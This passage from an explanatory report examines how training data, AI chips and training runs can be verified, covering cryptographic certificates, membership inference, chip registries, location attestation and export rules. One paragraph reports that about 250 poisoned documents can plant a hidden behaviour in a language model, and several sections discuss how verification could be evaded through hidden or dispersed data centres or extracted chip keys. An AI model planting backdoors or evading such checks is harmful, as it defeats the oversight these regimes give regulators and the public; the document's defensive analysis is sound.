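Some cryptographers want to replace these statistical tests with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit. The developer commits to a dataset and model weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can later ask questions about the dataset and weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) extends this kind of proof to fine-tuning and ties it to the data's provenance. In principle, an auditor could use such a system to check that a given text was not used, by asking whether the committed dataset contains it.

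These proofs are slow. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) notes that one is advertised as taking less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, but the hospital's base model has 7,000 times as many.

Liu and Sharma's own system produces a certificate during training. It records fingerprints of each update's data and of the model before and after the update, in a signed chain that nobody should be able to edit later. It also repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates to check whether the declared data and code give the recorded result. Undeclared text changes that result, so the verifier can detect it without knowing what it is. If a developer added text to 100 updates, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. For 500 updates, it would be under 1 per cent. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the system reliably caught additions that Choi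 and colleagues' statistical approach could not.

The certificate can support claims that data was used and claims that it was not, but a verifier needs both the model and the training data to run every check. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. In their main tests, which split the training across two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the certificate. This is a considerable advance on 2023, but still far from a training run on 2,000 chips.

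The practical version of the certificate also relies on a disguised program that runs alongside the training code, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this program. That may be reasonable for the users they had in mind, researchers who want others to trust their results. A hostile government would have far more reason to attack the program and more people to do it. Fingerprints also depend on exact text, as Shen and colleagues point out about cryptographic methods in general, so proving that a document is absent from the training data doesn't rule out a paraphrase of it.

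### Testing from outside

A patient who suspects that a developer trained a model on her medical records will not receive a transcript or a certificate, but she may be able to query the model. Membership inference uses a model's responses to try to determine whether a text was in its training set. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text and treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it. But the loss can also be low because the text is easy to predict, as with a standard consent form.

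Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random text from the training set above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Early results on large language models, including those in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), were often barely better than guessing. Other researchers reported scores of about 0.8, but many of them used unseen texts written after the model's training ended. A test can separate those from the training texts by their age alone, without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

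The early tests also took little compute. A stronger kind uses reference models, which the tester trains on similar data, some with the text in question and some without it. The tester measures how much training on that text changes a model, then compares the suspect model with both groups. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to a billion parameters, to find out whether such tests work.

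Tests for whether a text was in the training data had only modest success when Hayes and colleagues trained models in the usual way, with a single pass through a suitably large dataset. The best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the billion-parameter model scored 0.553. Repeating the data helped, and the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten passes. Even so, results for individual texts were unstable, and many could reverse with a different random ordering of the data. Of the 1,000 texts that the test ranked as most likely to be training data for one model, 287 were not.

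Almost no outsider could run this test. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each attack. Training 128 models the size of the hospital's base model would take about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the tester would also need to know how the developer trained the original. The results come from models much smaller than current commercial ones, so the exact scores may not carry over, but they give little reason to think a patient with only a laptop could run a useful test.

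A higher AUC would still not be enough for a court. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that anyone who offers a positive result as proof has to show the test's false positive rate, which is how often it gives that result for a model that did not train on the text. Measuring this rate would require versions of the same model trained without the text. The rate remains unknown because the accuser doesn't know what else was in the training set and cannot afford to retrain the model.

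Zhang and colleagues instead recommend three kinds of evidence that a model was trained on particular data. An owner can plant a canary, a distinctive random string, in a document before publishing it. Suppose the owner draws the string at random from 1,000 possibilities and keeps the other 999 private. A model that was not trained on the document would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of assigning the published string the highest probability of the thousand, whatever else it was trained on. An owner can also watermark the data with a faint statistical pattern, or extract a long passage of it from the model. The first two methods work only for owners who prepared before the developer collected the data, and extraction works only for texts that the model has memorised well. A negative result from any of the three would not establish that the data went unused.

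### Searching the data itself

If the dataset is public, a verifier can search it without involving the model. LAION-5B, a public collection of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images, came out in 2022. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained child sexual abuse material; the count usually given is 1,008 instances. Outsiders could discover this because the dataset was public and they could compare its images with fingerprints of known illegal ones. A closed dataset could have contained the same images without anyone outside the company that held it finding out.

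The discovery came more than a year after release, when developers had already trained an unknown number of models on the data. A web address may also lead to a different picture, or none, by the time someone checks it. The material was also rare, at about one entry in 5.8 million, so an inspector who opened a million entries at random would have had less than a one-in-six chance of seeing any of the 1,008.

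Rare documents can also strongly affect a model's behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behaviour in a language model (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). Roughly the same number was enough for every model size they tried, even though the larger models were trained on much more data. The largest models tested were small by commercial standards, and it is uncertain how far the result extends to bigger models or more complicated behaviours.

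If it does extend, sampling will be a poor defence. Suppose a corpus contains N documents, of which k are malicious, and an inspector reads n at random. The chance of drawing none of the malicious ones is approximately

(1 − k/N)ⁿ ≈ e^(−kn/N).

A random sample of n documents has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the k documents being sought, out of N in total, if n is about 3N/k. The hospital's base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is 15 billion documents at an assumed 1,000 tokens each.

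| Bad documents | Share of the corpus | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance of drawing one |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 15,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 250 | 1 in 60 million | 180 million |

At a minute per document, the last sample would take three million hours to read, and the inspector would also have to recognise the malicious document. If the number of malicious documents stays at 250 while corpora grow, the required sample will grow in proportion. Sampling is suited to finding common faults, such as a shortage of records from elderly patients, for which a few hundred documents may be enough.

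Software can search every document for a known pattern, but not for one that nobody has thought of. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, explains that ordinary security measures such as access controls and encryption do not address poisoned training data, and recommends purpose-built filters and closer checks on suppliers. A certificate like Liu and Sharma's would reveal undeclared documents, but if the malicious documents were in the declared dataset, the certificate would be valid and the model would still have the hidden behaviour.

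### What the law makes developers disclose

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supplies the form and describes it as a common minimal baseline. According to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, an independent collection of the published summaries, providers give a broad size range for the data in each medium, the date when collection ended, and yes-or-no answers about categories of sources. Providers publish the forms themselves, and there is no central register.

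The duty took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. As enforcement started, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries and believed that another 20 models should have had one, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It had graded 38 of the summaries, mostly C for transparency and C-minus to D for usefulness. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 summaries, so many more providers now publish something, but it still describes problems with vague and incomplete information. It also cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance.

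California's AB 2013, in force since the start of 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites, including the sources, the approximate number of data points, any synthetic data, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. An earlier draft required "a description" of the data, but legislators softened this to "a high-level summary" after industry objected. Shen and colleagues examined the first responses. OpenAI posted a short general document, Google published a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, and Anthropic gave the most detail. None was specific enough for people to learn whether a developer had used their work or records. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to speak and to reveal trade secrets.

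AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to use a general law against unfair competition, which carries penalties of up to 2,500 dollars per violation. They contrast this with EU fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A frank disclosure could also give copyright owners grounds to sue, so a developer may find it cheaper to be vague. Shen and colleagues compare these laws to American food labelling. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this sampling. Training data disclosures are harder to check than food labels, because nobody can measure the share of licensed text in a finished model the way a laboratory can measure vitamins in food.

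Courts can get further by ordering access to the data. Shen and colleagues mention a US district court order that let data owners inspect training data in a case against OpenAI. Inspectors with that access can search for exact passages, but they may miss paraphrases and translations, and they still have to trust that the developer handed over the whole dataset.

### The data stage on the six tests

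The best feature of a check on data is that it can happen before training. A developer can commit to its dataset in advance, and an inspector who finds stolen patient records at that point can stop the run. Membership inference and public summaries come much later, usually after the model is in use. Few developers train very large models, so having each one prove what data it used is manageable, but the websites and companies that supply the data are too numerous to check individually.

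Anyone can inspect a published dataset, but most commercial developers keep theirs closed, and the more reliable verification methods require access to the data, the code or the weights. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could give the verifier only fingerprints of the files, and bring the full files to a secure, disconnected computer cluster that both sides trust. The methods are good at detecting large omissions but poor at detecting small additions, unless a certificate like Liu and Sharma's can work at full scale and against a determined opponent. For a regulator, the overhead is moderate, at about 1.3 per cent of training compute plus any re-execution, and nearly all of it applies to runs that were already expensive.

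A rival state would probably not accept evidence from the developer's own computers, and the developer's government would be reluctant to hand over a transcript. A regulator with legal powers could demand both the dataset and the transcript, which would make it fairly easy to check claims that particular data was used. The regulator would still struggle to confirm that 15 billion documents include no unlawfully obtained patient record, especially if it has no copy of the record to search for.

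The hospital's problem is smaller because the vendor's fine-tuning set has only about 100,000 documents, at 1,000 tokens per document. The hospital can fingerprint every record it approves, and an inspector can compare those fingerprints with the vendor's training file in seconds. If they match, the file contains only approved records. The hospital would still have to trust that the vendor trained on that file alone, but the vendor has little to gain from lying.

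## Can the chips be counted and located?

Chips are easier to account for than training data. A few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and the factories' owners know how many they shipped. A verifier could start from those figures, keep a running total, and look for chips that go missing. Nobody outside a developer knows how large its training dataset was, so a verifier struggles to show that a list of the data is complete.

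### A few firms

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues for tracking AI chips on the grounds that few companies can make them. (A GPU is the type of processor that does most AI work.) Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, called high-bandwidth memory.

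Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could monitor production continuously and, in the worst case, halt it, because there are so few plants to watch. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

However, China is building its own supply. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall article by a former congressman, puts Huawei's shipments of AI chips within China at 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. A registry could include those chips only with the Chinese government's help. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect the supply chain as a whole to stay concentrated for some years.

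### Following a chip from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that tracks every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. In practice, the manufacturer might register a serial number when a chip passes its final test. Each buyer would then record the transfer, and the data centre's operator would record the installation. The verifier could check a simple balance:

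chips completed = chips installed + chips in transit or storage + chips destroyed

Suppose the factories report 100,000 chips. Inspectors count 97,000 in data centres and 2,000 in warehouses, and the owners have records showing that 500 were destroyed. The other 500 are missing. That is a quarter of the 2,000 chips that could train the hospital's base model in three months, so the verifier would have good reason to ask where they went.

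For new chips, this balance solves much of the completeness problem, because the total comes from someone other than the data centre's operator. It doesn't cover chips sold before the registry began. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that owners declare their existing chips, and that international inspectors visit to count them and set up cameras to show whether any leave. Governments could start immediately, but only where they had physical access to the data centres.

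Scher and Thiergart also consider having chips prove their location over a network, which would spare the operator repeated visits. This would require new chips or an extra processor beside each existing chip, and probably stronger protection against tampering.

### How a chip proves its identity

Before a verifier can locate a chip remotely, it has to know which chip is answering. Remote attestation provides this in four steps:

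1. Device key. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key, a secret number that the chip uses to sign messages. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check those signatures but not to make them.
2. Measurement. The chip's security hardware computes fingerprints of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and of its settings.
3. Signature. The chip signs these measurements together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
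4. Check. The verifier confirms that the certificate came from the manufacturer and compares the measurements with the expected values for approved firmware.

Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for owners of Nvidia's data-centre chips, includes a check of this kind. According to Nvidia, a program on the customer's server collects signed measurements from the chip and sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, although Fleet Intelligence also monitors the older Hopper chips, such as the H100.

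Passing the check shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running firmware that Nvidia approved, provided that Nvidia has protected its keys and published honest reference values. Running the check on another company's system doesn't remove this dependence. Intel's attestation service can check an Nvidia chip locally, but Intel says it still relies on Nvidia for the reference values and certificate status. The hospital can probably accept this, because Nvidia has little stake in whether the cloud firm keeps its promises to one customer. The Chinese government would have more reason to object, since Nvidia is subject to US law.

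Confidential computing uses attestation to protect data from the machine's owner. The processor runs a program inside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operator can't read. Suppose the hospital doesn't want the cloud firm's staff to see nurses' questions. It asks the server for an attestation that covers the software in the protected area, and sends a decryption key that works only inside that area if the measurements match software it has approved. Changing the software would change the measurements, and the hospital would withhold the key.

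Scher and Thiergart suggest that two governments could use the same technique to test a model together. Only code that both had approved would run, and neither would see the other's secrets. They caution that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

### Distance from delay

A valid attestation could come from anywhere in the world. To find out where the chip is, the verifier can send it a random number from a server at a known location and time how long the chip takes to sign and return the number.

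Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the round trip takes t seconds, the distance d between the chip and the server can be at most

d = 200,000 × t / 2 km.

For a round trip of 1 millisecond, or 0.001 seconds,

d = 200,000 × 0.001 / 2 = 100 km.

The chip is probably closer than that, because computing a signature takes time and cables rarely run in a straight line. An operator can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Radio signals travel faster through air than light does through fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum and put the limit at 150 km. With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where all the circles overlap.

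Enforcing export rules often requires much less precision. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km, or 1,500 km on the cautious assumption. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip isn't there or on the more distant Chinese mainland. The verifier still doesn't know which building the chip is in, or even whether it is in Singapore or Malaysia. Scher and Thiergart count revealing only a general location among the method's advantages, and it may help persuade operators to agree to the check.

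All of this assumes that the private key is still inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart identify protecting the key as the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. A chip may also stop replying because it has broken down, lost its connection or been taken out of the country. Somebody would have to visit the site to find out which.

### What Nvidia does now

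Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional service. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia described the tool as a secure way to verify the location and identity of customers' products for export compliance. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the information is for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

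At the time, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That was roughly 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten estimate at 20.2 million.

It is unclear how precisely the tool locates a chip. Nvidia explains the identity check in its technical account, but not how the tool works out a location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server data and signal delay. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, citing Reuters, compares its precision to that of ordinary internet geolocation. Precision at that level would usually be enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai if the operator was honest.

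The arrangement also relies on customers installing the program on their own servers. Nvidia has said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors, which may reassure foreign buyers but leaves the verifier more dependent on software that the buyer controls. If a customer removed the program, their servers would stop reporting to Nvidia, and it is unclear what would happen next. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no specific enforcement procedure or penalty.

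### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers want to make such checks compulsory. They introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. By early December 2026, it was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the act, and that the last senator who needed to approve it had done so. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

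The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would accept inspections of facilities, statements by companies, or location signals from the chips. A signal from a chip with a well-protected key would be hard to fake, which makes it much stronger evidence than a company's statement, which only repeats the claim being checked. The law's value will therefore depend on which kinds of evidence the department accepts. Rehman, who has no legal background, also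 points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip firms, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but Nvidia's announcement later that month makes his account more plausible. It is now harder to argue that coarse location checks are infeasible when the customer cooperates, but they are still largely untested against a determined smuggler.

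The columnist in Townhall worries instead that tracked chips would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. He compares them to commercial satellites, which he voted in 1998 to put under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. If he is right, a strict tracking law could provide good information about a shrinking share of the world's chips. But building those satellites required a foreign industry, and buyers of AI chips have few alternatives as long as TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors.

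The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that espionage allegations involving Nvidia had given the bill new momentum, and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the allegations unfounded and intended to smear Beijing. His response did not address chip tracking, but China would have obvious grounds to object to it if an American company held the keys and could see where Chinese organisations kept their hardware.

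### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them. It can rent computing from a data centre in Malaysia, for instance, while the chips there stay at their approved address and pass every location check.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, used to treat renting out computing capacity as outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance that this was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. The bureau changed course in November 2026, explaining that its new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

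Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers.

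The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At the rate per chip assumed earlier, 760 chips could train the hospital's base model in about eight months.

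The rule covers use as well as delivery. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to a restricted customer. But the rule relies mainly on customer records. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) advises exporters that they must obtain information about a foreign data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre refuses, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. Exporters therefore have a strong reason to ask, but the answers come from a company that wants to buy chips.

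The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. Nvidia has said it will comply worldwide and has asked Congress to write the rule into law.

### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Registries and customer checks miss a data centre that nobody has reported. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international agreement into three sub-problems: preventing escape (stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules), preventing uncontrolled acquisition (stopping new chips from going anywhere else), and detecting hidden capacity (finding chips that are already elsewhere). They then consider what happens to each sub-problem as violations require less computing.

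Inspectors can still prevent escape on a small scale because they already know where the chips are and can cut the power as a last resort. The same is broadly true of new chips, which start in a monitored factory, though a smaller theft would matter more. Hidden capacity is harder to find because inspectors don't know where to start looking, and a smaller site leaves fewer traces.

Koopmanschap and Barten illustrate the gap with figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China in general and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch located far fewer chips than it traced to owners. The data centres in its catalogue held only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total. Epoch was looking for large, conspicuous sites,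 so a government could certainly find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the remaining chips would be traced with further work, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably have innocent owners, but a million chips is 500 times as many as the hospital's base model needed.

Satellites can search without the other country's permission. They look mainly for cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes, measured in H100s or the equivalent:

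| Chips at the site | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | Similar units on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

They conclude that satellite detection is reliable down to about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide. The evidence for that figure is limited to one open study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. A government with better images and other intelligence might do better. Still, a site with the 2,000 chips that could have trained the hospital's base model would use only about 2 MW.

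Electricity records might help if the utility cooperates, but other customers also have large, steady demand. A 10 MW data centre resembles a cryptocurrency mine or a factory, and a 0.1 MW one is among millions of medium-sized commercial customers. A wider search also produces more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If a test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 1,000 sites, inspectors would make ten wasted visits. For 30,000 sites they would make 300, many of them in countries that might take offence.

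Deliberate concealment makes counting and locating chips less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a search could not fully rule out even a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. Whistleblowers may be more useful than satellites for finding large sites, because these sites need many staff.

Controlling new chips would make the search easier over time. If no new chips could reach hidden sites, a government would need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began.

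### Training across many sites

A developer can also divide a training run between data centres. Developers normally put a run's chips in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Some methods need less communication, and Scher and Thiergart expect these to let many data centres act as one. For example, they say a site with 5,000 chips could matter as part of a larger run. They add that if an agreement banned large runs, a violator would have a reason to disperse its chips even if that was inefficient.

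Suppose a developer split the 2,000-chip run equally between 20 sites. Each would have 100 chips and might fit in a 12-metre container. An inspector who had a 5 per cent chance of finding any one site, independently of the rest, would have a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

chance of finding at least one. Dispersal therefore has risks for the violator, since more sites mean more places to make a mistake. But the inspector who found a single container would see 100 chips, which many organisations could have for ordinary reasons, and would still have to show that they were part of something larger.

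BIS has anticipated this for rented computing, and counts "linked data centres" together if they share work as a single system. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster expect industry to comment on the details of this counting. The rule works only if someone knows that the data centres are linked. For similar reasons, Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over looking for secret data centres. A registry can show that 2,000 chips are missing without anyone having to find the 20 containers that hold them.

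### What location does not show

A location check cannot show what a chip is computing. The result would be the same whether the chip was answering nurses' questions or training another model.

Counting and locating chips also doesn't identify who is using them. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) makes this point about Nvidia's tool. The remote-access rule therefore has to rely on customer records. To learn what work the chips are doing, a verifier has to examine the developer's records or measure activity inside the data centre, such as power use and network traffic. A reliable count still limits the training runs that a developer can plausibly claim.

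### Chips against the six tests

Chip production has fewer parties to check than any other stage of the supply chain. A registry could begin with a handful of manufacturers, although Chinese production would need a separate arrangement. Inspectors with access to a site can count the chips by hand, and those without access can use sales records, satellite images and signal delay. These remote methods are less useful for small sites.

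Chips, unlike documents, are also difficult to fake, and an inspector can see the empty space left when one is removed from a data centre. Remote checks are weaker because they depend on a key staying secret and, at present, on one American company. They reveal much less about a developer than inspecting its data or weights would, though a government may treat even the location of a military data centre as secret.

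A missing shipment can reveal a problem months before anyone finishes training a model with its chips. Nvidia provides Fleet Intelligence free of charge, and inspections would cost little compared with a data centre. Delays may cost legitimate buyers more. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which supplies Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements.

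Counting and locating chips does little for the hospital unless its contract requires the cloud firm to process patient data in a particular country. A location check could then help confirm where the chips are, but not where the firm sends copies of the data. A regulator gains more, because it can compel manufacturers to report sales and can compare a developer's declared training run with the hardware the developer owned.

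A rival state would gain the most from a reliable chip count, but it would also have the most to negotiate. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how China and the United States could each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. A registry run by either country alone would give the other little assurance, so each side would probably want its own inspectors at the factories and packaging plants, and a way to check chip identities that didn't depend on the other side's companies.

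## Can a large training run be verified?

A chip count sets an upper limit on what a developer could have trained, but it doesn't show what the chips were used for. Suppose a developer reports using 10,000 chips for 90 days on one training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times the compute used to train the hospital's base model. A verifier would want to know whether that run happened as described, and whether the developer also used the chips to train anything else.

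Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems, since a developer could lie about either. In their framework, published as a working paper by the research institute RAND, a verifier must establish four things: that declared work happened as declared, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres are hidden. They propose gathering the evidence in six largely independent ways, which they call layers.

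| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed logs of what each chip ran | Chips may be hackable, and the verifier may distrust their maker |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors, with re-execution | Power draw and similar measurements; repeated parts of the declared work | Imprecise, and needs computers that both sides trust |
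| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacking | Third parties can't easily check it |

Governments already know how to run the last three layers, so they could start using them with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems.

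### Keeping a record of the run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme on which much later work builds. (Chinchilla is a language model from Google's DeepMind.) It combines logs on the chips with records that the developer keeps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. Developers spread a large model over many chips, so each snapshot holds only a piece of the model.
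2. The firmware computes a fingerprint of the snapshot. It stores the fingerprint where nothing else can overwrite it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The weights themselves stay with the developer.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript (the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints) and makes a hash commitment to it.
4. The verifier picks some of the developer's chips at random. An inspector confirms their serial numbers, reads their logs and looks for signs of tampering, either at the data centre or at a neutral site.
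5. For every fingerprint in a log, the developer has to identify the transcript that led to it. The two sides then test whether training as the transcript describes would have produced that snapshot.
6. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can work out the run's total compute, or what kinds of data went into it, and compare the answer with the rule.

Even a small piece of a model contains millions of numbers, all of which depend on the data and settings used earlier in training. Shavit thinks it plausible, but has not proved, that a developer could not find a second convincing training history that produces the same numbers.

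Larger runs take fewer inspections to catch, because they leave snapshots on more chips. Shavit calculated how many chips a verifier would have to inspect for a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days, if each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average. For a developer with 100,000 chips, it would take 24,300 inspections a year to catch runs the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP), 771 to catch runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, and 60 to catch runs of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Strictly, the 90 per cent figure applies only to runs that continue to twice the permitted size, since few chips would log a snapshot just after a run crossed the limit.

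Monitoring the world's chips for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming, as Shavit does, that there are 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Doubling the number of chips would roughly double the number of inspections needed.

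The snapshots would slow training a little, because the chips in a run work in step and a pause on one can hold up the rest. With 10,000 chips there would be 1,000 snapshots a day, or one every 86 seconds. If each caused a one-second pause, the run would take about 1 per cent longer.

The scheme has larger weaknesses in the hardware. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip could defeat its protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. Many older chips lack the security features that the logging requires. Some chips would also need an exemption until somebody finds a simple way for the firmware to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

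### Re-executing a sample

To avoid repeating the whole run, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier pick random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, start from the earlier one, repeat the declared training and compare the result with the later one. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling documents. If 1 per cent of these segments are false, 300 random checks have a

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

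chance of finding at least one.

This figure does not depend on the length of the run. If the checkpoints divide the run into 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3 per cent of the training, and with 30,000 segments they repeat 1 per cent. But more checkpoints need more storage. At two bytes per number, one copy of the hospital's 70-billion-parameter base model takes 140 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies would take 1,400 terabytes. To restart training accurately, the verifier would also need the training algorithm's running records, which take up more space still.

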